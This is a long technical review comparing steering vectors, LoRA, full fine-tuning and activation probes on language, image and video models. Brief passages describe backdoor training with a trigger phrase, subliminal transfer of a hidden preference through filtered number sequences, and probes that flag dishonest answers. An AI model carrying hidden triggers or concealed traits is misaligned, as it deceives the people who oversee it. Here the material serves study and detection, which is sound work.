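The team trained rank-4 LoRA and full models with the same procedure. They used GSM8K, which has 8,790 grade-school problems, and MATH, which has 12,000 harder ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 test problems from the same dataset, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. The Qwen models are from the 2.5 series and the Llama models are from the 3.1 series.

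| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen Math 1.5B | Llama 8B | Llama Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | Steering vectors | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | LoRA | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | Full fine-tuning | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Untrained | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| MATH | Steering vectors | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
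| MATH | LoRA | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| MATH | Full fine-tuning | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieved between 80 and 116 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement. Sinii and colleagues also tested each trained model on the dataset it hadn't trained on, which gives 16 comparisons in all. The vectors beat full fine-tuning in five, tied in one and lost in ten, and scored 1.5 points lower on average. LoRA scored 0.7 points higher than full fine-tuning on average and beat the vectors in 13 of the 16.

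The vectors fell short most consistently on Qwen 2.5 Math, where they trailed full fine-tuning by 4 to 7 points in all four comparisons. Sinii and colleagues suspect that the vectors fall short because they add the same shift at every token. LoRA, whose shift depends on the token, reduced the gap on this model to less than 2 points. But LoRA also had more trainable parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of varying the shift from that of extra capacity.

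The vectors' largest gains over full fine-tuning probably occurred because the full model was poorly trained. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, both LoRA and the vectors beat full fine-tuning on MATH by about 7 to 9 points, although full fine-tuning can represent any change that LoRA can. The team attributes the gap to less overfitting when fewer parameters are trained. A poorly chosen learning rate could also explain it, and the team acknowledges trying only a narrow range of training settings.

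Much of the improvement in the two general-purpose base models probably comes from learning to finish answers in the required form, rather than from better mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1 percent on GSM8K before this training, while the Instruct version, already trained to follow instructions, scored 66 percent. The reward counts only answers in a box, so a base model can solve a problem and still get no credit. A fixed vector can also teach a model the required form more easily than it can teach arithmetic.

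In a follow-up experiment, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at just one layer of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*). A vector at the last layer can't affect any further computation and can only make some next tokens more likely than others, yet it closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of a solution. Starting every solution with "To", without any vector, raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training. Fixing the first word worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the best word was "Step" and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

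### Image and video generators

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on models that turn written prompts into images or videos. These models start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Reinforcement learning can improve how accurately they write requested words or how well they arrange several objects. The right words and objects change with every prompt, so one would expect these improvements to require a different change to the activations each time.

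The team took eight public models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce each improvement by adding fixed vectors to the original model. The vectors varied by layer and by stage of noise removal, but not by prompt. For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained by reinforcement learning.

The team computed the vectors in two ways. The first method, similar to difference in means, averaged the difference between the two models' activations. The second method started from those averages and used gradient descent to make the steered model's output match the improved model's at each step. The table shows the share of the reward improvement that each set of vectors recovered.

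| Model | What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | Human preference, with no penalty for drifting from the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct text in the image | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct arrangement of objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
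| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, second measure | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Correct solution of visual puzzles | 60.8% | 89.8% |

As with language models, a poor result from averaging is weak evidence of what a fixed vector can do. For text in images, training raised the share from 21.5 to 94.4 percent without changing the form of the edit.

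Vectors would not have matched just any small change to the weights this closely. Meral and colleagues replaced part of two of the trained LoRAs with random numbers, scaled to change the model's output by roughly as much, and fitted vectors to the result. These vectors removed 33 to 44 percent of the difference in output, compared with 69 to 87 percent for vectors fitted to the original LoRAs.

These vectors copied an improvement that others had already found by training weights. To test whether reinforcement learning could find such vectors directly, the team started from zero and trained only the vectors on SD3.5-M. The vectors achieved 103.6 percent of the original improvement on human preference and 104.6 percent on text. Raters liked the resulting images about as much as those from the models with trained weights.

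A fixed vector can have a different effect on each prompt because the rest of the model still responds to the prompt. In SD3.5-M, the parts of the image take information from the words of the prompt through attention, and the vectors change what they take. When Meral and colleagues restored the original information at that point and left everything else steered, only 20.5 percent of the improvement in text remained. The same restoration removed most of the improvement in the image models trained by reinforcement learning.

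Meral and colleagues also separated the benefit of input-dependent shifts from the benefit of extra parameters, which the mathematics experiment could not do. They fitted LoRAs with the same number of parameters as the vectors, on the same samples. In six of seven comparisons, they found no detectable difference between the LoRAs and the vectors. In the seventh, on Wan2.1, the LoRA recovered 69.7 percent of the improvement and the vectors recovered 111.9 percent.

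#### Teaching a model new faces

The result changed when the team tested supervised fine-tuning that taught FLUX.1-dev to draw new people. They invented six people and produced ten images of each. For each person, they trained a LoRA on the ten images, then fitted vectors and a same-size LoRA to reproduce what the first LoRA had learned. They used a face-recognition model to score the faces on 25 new prompts.

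| Person | Steering vectors | Same-size LoRA | LoRA's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 82% | 14 |
| 2 | 71% | 85% | 14 |
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 8 |
| 4 | 79% | 89% | 10 |
| 5 | 83% | 91% | 8 |
| 6 | 71% | 85% | 14 |

The percentages are shares of the original LoRA's gain in facial similarity. The same-size LoRA did better than the vectors for every person. The vectors could reproduce a person's general look, but the result was often someone else. On four public models trained on other subjects, the vectors also lost fine details, such as the painted face of a cat toy.

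The weight-based method did better even though the training set had only ten images. Fixed vectors had performed about as well as weight-based training when there were thousands of prompts and rewards. These results are the opposite of what the rule of thumb predicts, and they suggest that what a model has to learn from the examples can matter more than how many there are.

The experiment introduced new content and supervised training at the same time, so it doesn't show which one caused the change. In the comparison by Adila and colleagues, fixed vectors at every block came fairly close to full fine-tuning even with supervised training, which suggests that the content caused it.

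### Can a vector add anything new?

A common explanation for these results is that a vector can strengthen what a model already represents but can't store much that is new. Sinii and colleagues give this explanation for mathematics, and Meral and colleagues give it for images. Two studies of how fine-tuning generalizes reach similar conclusions.

#### Naming a hidden city

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, cited in the theory section for its analysis of LoRA adapters, also trained steering vectors directly. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, then was tested on whether it could name the hidden city, such as Tokyo, and answer other questions about it. In another, it learned to predict the outputs of an unnamed function and was tested on whether it could describe the function. In a third, it learned to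 choose risky or safe options and was tested on whether it would describe itself accordingly.

Vectors matched or beat rank-64 LoRA on all these tests except a set of backdoor tasks, in which the model had to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared. With either method, the model learned this behavior almost perfectly on new examples like those in training but couldn't report having a backdoor. The backdoor tasks therefore don't show that LoRA can learn something a vector can't.

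The vector in the city task stores only a link between a code name the model had never seen and a city the model already knows well. The researchers also added the vector only at the code name's tokens, so training didn't have to determine when to apply it. Training one vector to identify a hundred hidden cities at once, with the same shift on every token, would be much harder.

#### Preferences hidden in numbers

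Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, told Qwen 2.5 7B that it loved cats and had it write number sequences. They filtered out sequences with any apparent link to cats and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest, with rank-8 LoRA. The copy named cats as its favorite animal 67.7 percent of the time, averaged over six runs, up from 2.0 percent before training.

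The instruction to love cats shifts the first model's activations, and averaging that shift gives a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the number sequences shifted the copy's activations in nearly the same direction, so the copy had in effect learned the vector. When the team removed the vector's direction from the first model while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference for cats transferred. When they instead undid the shift in the fine-tuned copy, the preference fell by more than half.

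The title overstates how complete this explanation is. Adding the learned vector to the original model did not reproduce the full preference for cats, and removing it from the copy left some of that preference in place. Blank and colleagues state that steering vectors don't account for the whole effect.

Their test of 16 animals is more informative about the hypothesis. If fine-tuning on the numbers can only strengthen an existing direction, a preference for an animal should not transfer when steering with that animal's vector doesn't change the model's preference. Neither steering nor fine-tuning produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Across all 16 animals, the correlation between the steering and fine-tuning results was 0.75, partly because some traits took longer to learn. Steering produced a preference for peacocks, for example, but fine-tuning did so only after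 ten passes through the data instead of two.

A test with random vectors helps explain the pattern. When the team steered a model with a random vector and trained a copy on the numbers it generated, the copy learned that vector too, but gained no recognizable trait. Training can put an arbitrary direction into a model, but the direction changes meaningful behavior only if the rest of the model already uses it.

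#### Testing the hypothesis

Some of this evidence is circular. Sinii and colleagues start from the working assumption that vectors can only amplify existing features, then take the vectors' success as a sign that the models could already reason. If a vector's success is the only evidence that the model already had an ability, no result could contradict the hypothesis. A proper test needs independent evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

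In one such check, Meral and colleagues selected prompts on which the original SD3.5-M had failed to arrange the objects correctly in three attempts. On a fourth attempt, it succeeded 14.9 percent of the time, so it could already do the task, though rarely. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 64 percentage points, and the vectors recovered 97.7 percent of that increase.

The invented faces test the other half of the hypothesis, because the model could not have seen these people. The vectors did worse than a LoRA of the same size, as the hypothesis predicts, but they still recovered at least two-thirds of the gain in similarity. A new face is partly a new combination of familiar features, such as a hairstyle and a face shape, and a vector seems able to specify much of that combination.

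Blank and colleagues also tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits, in which a student can learn to recognize digits from teacher outputs that have no direct connection to the digit classes. Accuracy exceeded 50 percent when they trained all the student's weights this way, but stayed near the 10 percent expected from guessing when they trained only its bias terms, which add fixed vectors. This fits the hypothesis, since such a network has no rich pretrained knowledge to strengthen, but results from a small digit classifier may not hold for language models.

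The hypothesis holds up as a rough guide. A clearer test would use one model and one training method to compare vectors with same-size LoRAs as the number of new facts grows from one to thousands. None of these studies did that. Meral and colleagues came closest, but they fitted a separate set of vectors for each person.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning as data grow

LoRA, too, might lack the capacity for larger datasets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. According to the summary of the Llama 2 7B results in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both settings. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the prompt-response pairs but not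 on the 20 billion tokens.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, published the most systematic later comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*, in 2025. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on two large datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. At first, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at the same rate per training step. Low-rank LoRA then began to fall behind, sooner at lower ranks. It kept learning after that, but less efficiently.

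#### When capacity runs out

A rough calculation suggests where this happens. Thinking Machines cite earlier work showing that neural networks can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and note that text typically contains about 1 bit per token that a language model can't predict. A LoRA with P parameters should therefore fill up after about

tokens = 2P

of training text. For Llama 3.1 8B, rank-1 LoRA on every weight matrix has about 3 million parameters. The last column below assumes responses of 500 tokens.

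| LoRA rank | Parameters | Tokens to fill it | Examples to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 6 million | 12,000 |
| 16 | about 45 million | 90 million | 180,000 |
| 256 | 700 million | 1.4 billion | 2.8 million |

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A model can learn a task without memorizing every token, which would let LoRA keep up for longer. But networks reach 2 bits per parameter only after very long training, so LoRA might fall behind sooner in a normal run.

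The estimate fits the 2024 result for 20 billion tokens. That is about 14 times what rank 256 could hold, and rank 256 trailed full fine-tuning. The estimate fits the result for 100,000 pairs less well. Rank 64 should have had enough capacity unless the average response was about 3,500 tokens long, yet it also trailed full fine-tuning. Training settings may explain the difference. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* notes that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to its learning rate, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

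#### Smaller datasets and replications

Most evidence suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform about equally on datasets well below these limits. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the supervised experiments with 6,400 examples and Qwen 3 4B, and again found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning using a learning rate about ten times as high.

Other comparisons do find a small deficit for LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes a 2022 comparison that chose models on held-out data and repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. The same paper cites an average deficit of 1.96 points across more than 100 tasks with T5, an older model. These gaps appear at training-set sizes far below those at which capacity should matter, so they probably have another cause, such as the choice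 of matrices or learning rate.

Raising the rank therefore does not reliably improve LoRA on a medium-sized dataset. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a test with 15,000 examples in which going from rank 16 to rank 32 lowered average accuracy on commonsense questions from 81.8 to 80.3 percent. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) compared ranks from 32 to 256 and found only marginal gains beyond a certain rank. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the training loss of Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 examples fell steadily from 1.13 at rank 4 to 0.99 at rank 32. But the model trained on each example three times, and a larger adapter can lower training loss by memorizing the examples.

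*Beware of the Batch Size* trained LoRA on 25,000 to 200,000 mathematics examples and found that larger datasets tolerated larger batches. A study that keeps the batch size fixed may therefore put LoRA at a disadvantage at some dataset sizes but not others, which would distort comparisons between them. Thinking Machines also found that, with 10,000 reasoning examples, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank.

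#### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

Supervised training provides information with every token of a response, while the kind of reinforcement learning used here provides only a single reward per response, or roughly 1 bit. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA has 3 million parameters, which can easily store that much, and it matched the best accuracy of full fine-tuning on both GSM8K and MATH.

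The rank-1 result may not hold for every model. *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Kaitchup, reports that Hugging Face's replication on its SmolLM3 model only partly confirmed the result.

By the same count, the 131,000 numbers in the steering vectors for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 262,000 bits. Sinii and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem on that model, so one pass through GSM8K would produce about 1.1 million rewards. By this measure the vectors were too small, yet they achieved 92 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement. The 13-parameter model of Morris and colleagues is a more extreme case, since it learned from about 90,000 scored responses. Most rewards must repeat information from earlier ones, so the number of rewards sets an upper limit on what a model might have to store, and the true amount can be far smaller.

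#### What this means for the smaller experiments

Thinking Machines also found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLPs, even with the same number of parameters and on a small dataset. Yang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both applied LoRA only to attention matrices, so their small-data comparisons may understate how well LoRA can do with their data.

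The learning rate could matter just as much. LoRA's correction starts at zero and takes time to grow, so short runs need a higher rate. Thinking Machines tentatively estimates that, for runs of fewer than about 100 updates, the best LoRA rate is 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues' runs with 10 demonstrations were much shorter than that, and they used the same learning rate for LoRA and contextual steering. A higher rate for LoRA might have narrowed steering's lead with the same 10 demonstrations.

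## Detection experiments: probes and fine-tuned classifiers

*AXBENCH* showed that a probe direction can detect a concept well and still fail to produce it when used for steering. A steering vector has to change the model's output while keeping the text fluent and relevant, whereas a probe only has to find a pattern that accompanies the behavior, even if the model doesn't use that pattern. Steering also has a high error floor when different inputs need different shifts, but this doesn't limit probes because they don't change activations. If fine-tuning overtakes probes, it may therefore need a very different number of labels than it needs to overtake steering.

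Detection also makes amounts of data easier to compare, because probes and fine-tuned detectors both learn from yes/no labels. Researchers don't have to decide how many labels equal one demonstration. Many of the studies below measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

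### Reading a property and causing it

In *AXBENCH*, Wu and colleagues tested most of the methods on both detection and steering, using the same 144 labeled responses per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
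| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three detectors are statistically tied, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The supervised steering vector is the oddest case, because it was trained by gradient descent only to produce the concept, yet it fails to produce it and detects it well.

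We can't locate a crossover from these scores because Wu and colleagues didn't test LoRA or full fine-tuning as detectors. The test may also be too easy to distinguish good detectors from each other. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect most of these concepts.

Hsu and colleagues tested whether directions that fine-tuning learns for control also work for detection. For each of their 11 tasks, they projected the activation at a prompt's last token onto a direction, which gives one number per layer. They fitted a linear classifier to that number on up to 100 labeled prompts and tested it on up to 100 others. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

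| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95.1 | 99.1 |
| LoRA | 71.9 | 93.3 |
| ReFT | 68.8 | 93.2 |
| Random, from a bell curve | 66.5 | 90.1 |
| Random, entries of +1 or −1 | 67.1 | 91.3 |

LoRA's directions detect only slightly better than random ones, so a team that fine-tunes a model for control doesn't also get a reliable monitor. But this is little evidence about how well LoRA would work if trained as a detector. The probe directions came from labeled prompts for these same detection tasks, while LoRA learned to write the right response from 10 demonstrations. Hsu and colleagues also tested only the direction that LoRA adds to the activations. The row of weights that sets the strength of the shift would be a more natural place to look for a detector.

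The distance between the two classes' average activations may explain why random directions reach 67 percent. In Varshney's experiment with harmful and harmless prompts, described earlier, the two averages were 33 to 61 standard deviations apart, measured by the standard deviation of a typical coordinate. A random direction in 1,536 dimensions typically captures about 1/√1536, or 1/39, of that distance, which leaves a gap of 0.8 to 1.6 standard deviations. If the projections follow bell curves, a gap of that size gives an average accuracy of roughly 63 to 71 percent. The best of 32 layers will do considerably better.

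### Detectors trained on the same labels

The clearest win for probes comes from research on language models as judges. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, wanted a model to say which of two texts was better, for example which of two summaries was more coherent. They ran the model twice on the same question, once ending with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token. From each activation they subtracted the average for that ending, which removes whatever the words "Choice 1" or "Choice 2" always contribute. They then trained a probe on the difference:

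p = σ(w·(h₁ − h₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are the centered activations and p is the probability that the first choice is better.

The probe was trained on 5,000 labeled comparisons. Three datasets covered text quality, and three covered common sense, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story. With the same number of examples, the probe scored higher than LoRA and full fine-tuning on both kinds of task, for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its lead was large on text quality and much smaller on common sense. The paper gives these scores only in plots.

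The fine-tuned models probably could have done better. They made a single pass through the 5,000 examples, and Maiya and colleagues describe no search for a good learning rate or number of passes. With batches of 128, for instance, one pass is only 39 updates. LoRA had ample capacity, with rank 64 on every weight matrix. The fine-tuned models also answered by generating their choice, while the probe read the activations directly, so the two methods differed in how the answer was read out as well as in which parameters were trained.

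A second probe gives a stronger reason to doubt these baselines. It uses no labels and takes the direction along which the differences h₁ − h₂ vary most. On text quality, this probe also beat the fine-tuned models by a wide margin. Full fine-tuning can adjust everything that feeds into the last layer, so after 5,000 labels it shouldn't lose to a label-free probe of that layer unless training was too short or otherwise badly set up.

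Maiya and colleagues explain this differently. Judgments of coherence or empathy are subjective, so a model needs many labels to learn how a particular group of raters decides, and fine-tuning has to set orders of magnitude more parameters than a probe does. They expect fine-tuning to overtake the probe once labels are plentiful, because it is more flexible, but they didn't vary the number of labels to find out how many it would take.

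More labels of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues trained probes on news summaries and tested them on story endings. The probe trained with labels had an F1 score of 0.78, while the label-free probe scored 0.99. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive calls that are correct with the share of actual positives it catches. The labels had made the probe rely more on features specific to summaries. Fine-tuned detectors face the related risk of distorted features on unfamiliar inputs, discussed in the theory section.

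Maiya and colleagues also checked whether the model used the direction their probe had found. They removed it from the last token's activation at every layer and asked the model to judge chatbot answers as usual. The model's F1 score changed by at most 0.03, so it could make the judgment without the direction, even though the direction predicts the judgment well. This is one more reason not to expect a good probe to be a good steering vector.

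Fine-tuning improves on linear probes at detecting made-up names, dates and other entities in long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compared linear probes with LoRA probes, which are trained together with low-rank changes to the model. The LoRA probes had higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, which covered two Llama models and four test sets. On long-form text, the linear probes scored between 0.85 and 0.87 and the LoRA probes between 0.89 and 0.91. Adapting the model's activations to the task evidently helped, although the linear probes already worked well.

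At 500 labels, the result depends on the dataset. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) trained a linear probe and a LoRA classifier on Qwen 3 0.6B to predict which of two chatbot responses people or other judges preferred.

| Dataset | Linear probe | LoRA classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 57.2 |
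| Nectar | 75.3 | 85.5 |

The probe beat LoRA on two of the three datasets, but LoRA won on Nectar by a much larger margin, so its average is slightly higher. On HH-RLHF, human annotators agree only about 63 percent of the time, so neither detector has much room to improve on the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Other comparisons match the probe against a different model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B outperformed every fine-tuned or prompted 1-billion-parameter detector it tested. Such a probe is useful to a team already running the larger model because it adds almost no computation. But the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning the larger model would have worked better. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes also beat larger prompted models at recognizing harmful requests, but those models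 had not been fine-tuned on the kind of data in the test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes rival fine-tuned classifiers in a system built for production.

### Varying the number of labels

Few studies vary the number of labels for both a probe and a fine-tuned detector. Most vary it only for the probe, which can show how many labels the probe needs before its performance levels off, but not how many a fine-tuned detector would need to outperform it.

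Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested the smallest numbers of positive examples. They considered a developer with thousands of examples of normal behavior and only a few verified cases of misbehavior. In one task, Gemma 2 9B read emails and the probes classified them as spam or not. In the other, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions under pressure to lie, and the probes classified its answers as honest or dishonest. The researchers tried 13 probe designs and reported averages for the five best.

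With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The gain in AUROC was 0.045 for spam, with 1,750 negatives, and 0.055 for honesty, with 340. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

The noise formula for a difference in means suggests why the benefit is limited. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the expected squared error of the difference is

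T/n₊ + T/n₋

where T is again the total variance of the activations. Five examples of each kind give an error of 2T/5. Adding thousands of negatives brings it down to about T/5, which is what 10 examples of each kind would give. Under this formula, unlimited negatives are worth at most a doubling of a balanced dataset, and doubling helps little once the noise is already small. Most of the probes in the study weren't differences in means, so this is only a guide.

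Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam emails modeled on the few real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. It helped more at a strict threshold, raising the share of spam caught by about 10 percentage points when the probe could wrongly flag only 1 percent of ordinary emails.

Increasing the positives to 10 or 20 times the real number gave worse results, especially when there were very few real emails. The researchers suspect that the probes learned the style of the generated emails, some of which were very similar to one another. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class got much worse, which would be expected if near-copies pull the average toward their shared style. But probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at 20 times.

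The spam test favored the probes because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma already classified correctly when prompted with a few examples. They did this to test whether a probe could extract information the model already contained, but it means that prompting would have made no mistakes on their test emails. They also included no fine-tuned detector, so the study supports the claim that a probe can work with a handful of positives, but not that a probe is the best choice with so few.

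The variety of the examples can matter more than their number. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes on between 10 and 590 machine-written conversations, with eight fresh draws at each size. The amount of data needed depended mainly on what it took to cover the kinds of conversation the probe would later be used on, and less on how hard each kind was to classify. A set of 100 labels may therefore be much more useful for training a probe in one study than in another.

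The most detailed sweep for a probe comes from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it needs a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. The researchers labeled each task automatically by running the model without tools and marking the task as needing one if the model got it wrong. The probe reads the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives its AUROC on 2,250 new tasks.

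| Labels | Qwen 3 1.7B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 14B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.813 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| 225 | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 450 | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| 675 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| 900 | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.936 |

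On Llama 3.1 8B, going from 90 to 225 labels raised AUROC by 0.062, while going from 450 to 900 raised it by only 0.013. The curve flattens early, as the rule of thumb predicts, but every model was still improving at 900 labels. The Llama probe has 135,168 weights, or about 1,500 per label when trained on 90 labels. It works with so few labels because training heavily penalizes large weights, so here too the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data a method needs.

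Some of the probe's success comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Within a single difficulty level, its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was between 0.87 and 0.89. Sun and colleagues also applied the Qwen 3 4B probe to six question-answering datasets with a search tool, where it scored between 0.68 and 0.80. New probes trained on at most 250 labels from each dataset did better on four of the six, so a few hundred relevant labels were usually more useful than 900 from elsewhere.

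The tool-use study compares the probe with fine-tuning as a way to control tool calls, but it has no fine-tuned detector. When the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the system starts the model's reply with a sentence saying it can solve the task directly. The results below are for Qwen 3 4B.

| Method | Training examples | Accuracy | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 89.2 | 0.94 |
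| Probe and opening sentence | 900 | 88.5 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 900 | 91.3 | 0.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6,000 | 90.0 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 6,000 | 89.6 | 0.94 |

The probe cut tool calls by 38 percent, while fine-tuning didn't reduce them even with over six times as many examples. However, the fine-tuned models learned to imitate complete solutions, an objective that didn't specifically penalize unnecessary calls, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a better objective might succeed. The probe was also less successful on Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduced calls by 36 percent but lowered accuracy from 79.5 to 69.7 percent.

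*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) is one of the few studies that vary the number of labels for a probe, LoRA and full fine-tuning together. It compares them on four standard tasks, using an encoder (a language model that represents text without generating any). The tasks are to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2 and MR), identify the topic of a news story (AG News), and judge whether a sentence is subjective (SUBJ). The table shows accuracy in a test with at most 128 labels.

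| Dataset | Linear probe | Probe with a prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| MR | 72.5 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| AG News | 84.1 | 83.2 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| SUBJ | 90.8 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.6 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning beat the plain probe on every task, by as much as 19 points, at a budget where the rule of thumb would favor the probe. Putting the text inside a prompt before reading the activations closed nearly all of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning on three of the four tasks. A prompt can make the model compute the property the probe is meant to detect, which may also be why the paired endings worked so well for Maiya and colleagues. With no labels, the encoder's accuracy was above 90 percent on both film-review tasks, higher than any result in the table for those tasks.

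Fine-tuning performed better with at most 128 labels in this study, while the probe performed better with 5,000 in the preference study. This is the reverse of what the rule predicts. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their results don't establish an opposite rule, but they do suggest that these choices can matter more than the number of labels.

### Label propagation

A probe can also label data for fine-tuning. In label propagation, researchers train a probe on a few labeled examples, use it to label a much larger dataset, and fine-tune the model on the result. Galatolo and Beloucif trained their probe on 500 labeled pairs of responses and used it to pick the better response in each of up to 50,000 unlabeled pairs. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels with direct preference optimization, using LoRA.

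To find the crossover, they compared this model with models trained directly on 500 to 5,000 original labels from HH-RLHF. Another language model judged which of the two responded better to each of 500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probe-labeled model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 |
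| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.9 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 |

Galatolo and Beloucif place the crossover between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for every model, but on Gemma 3 4B the probe-labeled model was already slightly behind at 1,000. With 500 prompts, each margin has a standard error of about 4 points, so the results at 1,000 labels are close to ties. By 2,500, training on the original labels is clearly better on all five models. Both methods end with a fine-tuned model, so the crossover is between two ways of getting labels for fine-tuning. The probe method also needs tens of thousands of unlabeled pairs.

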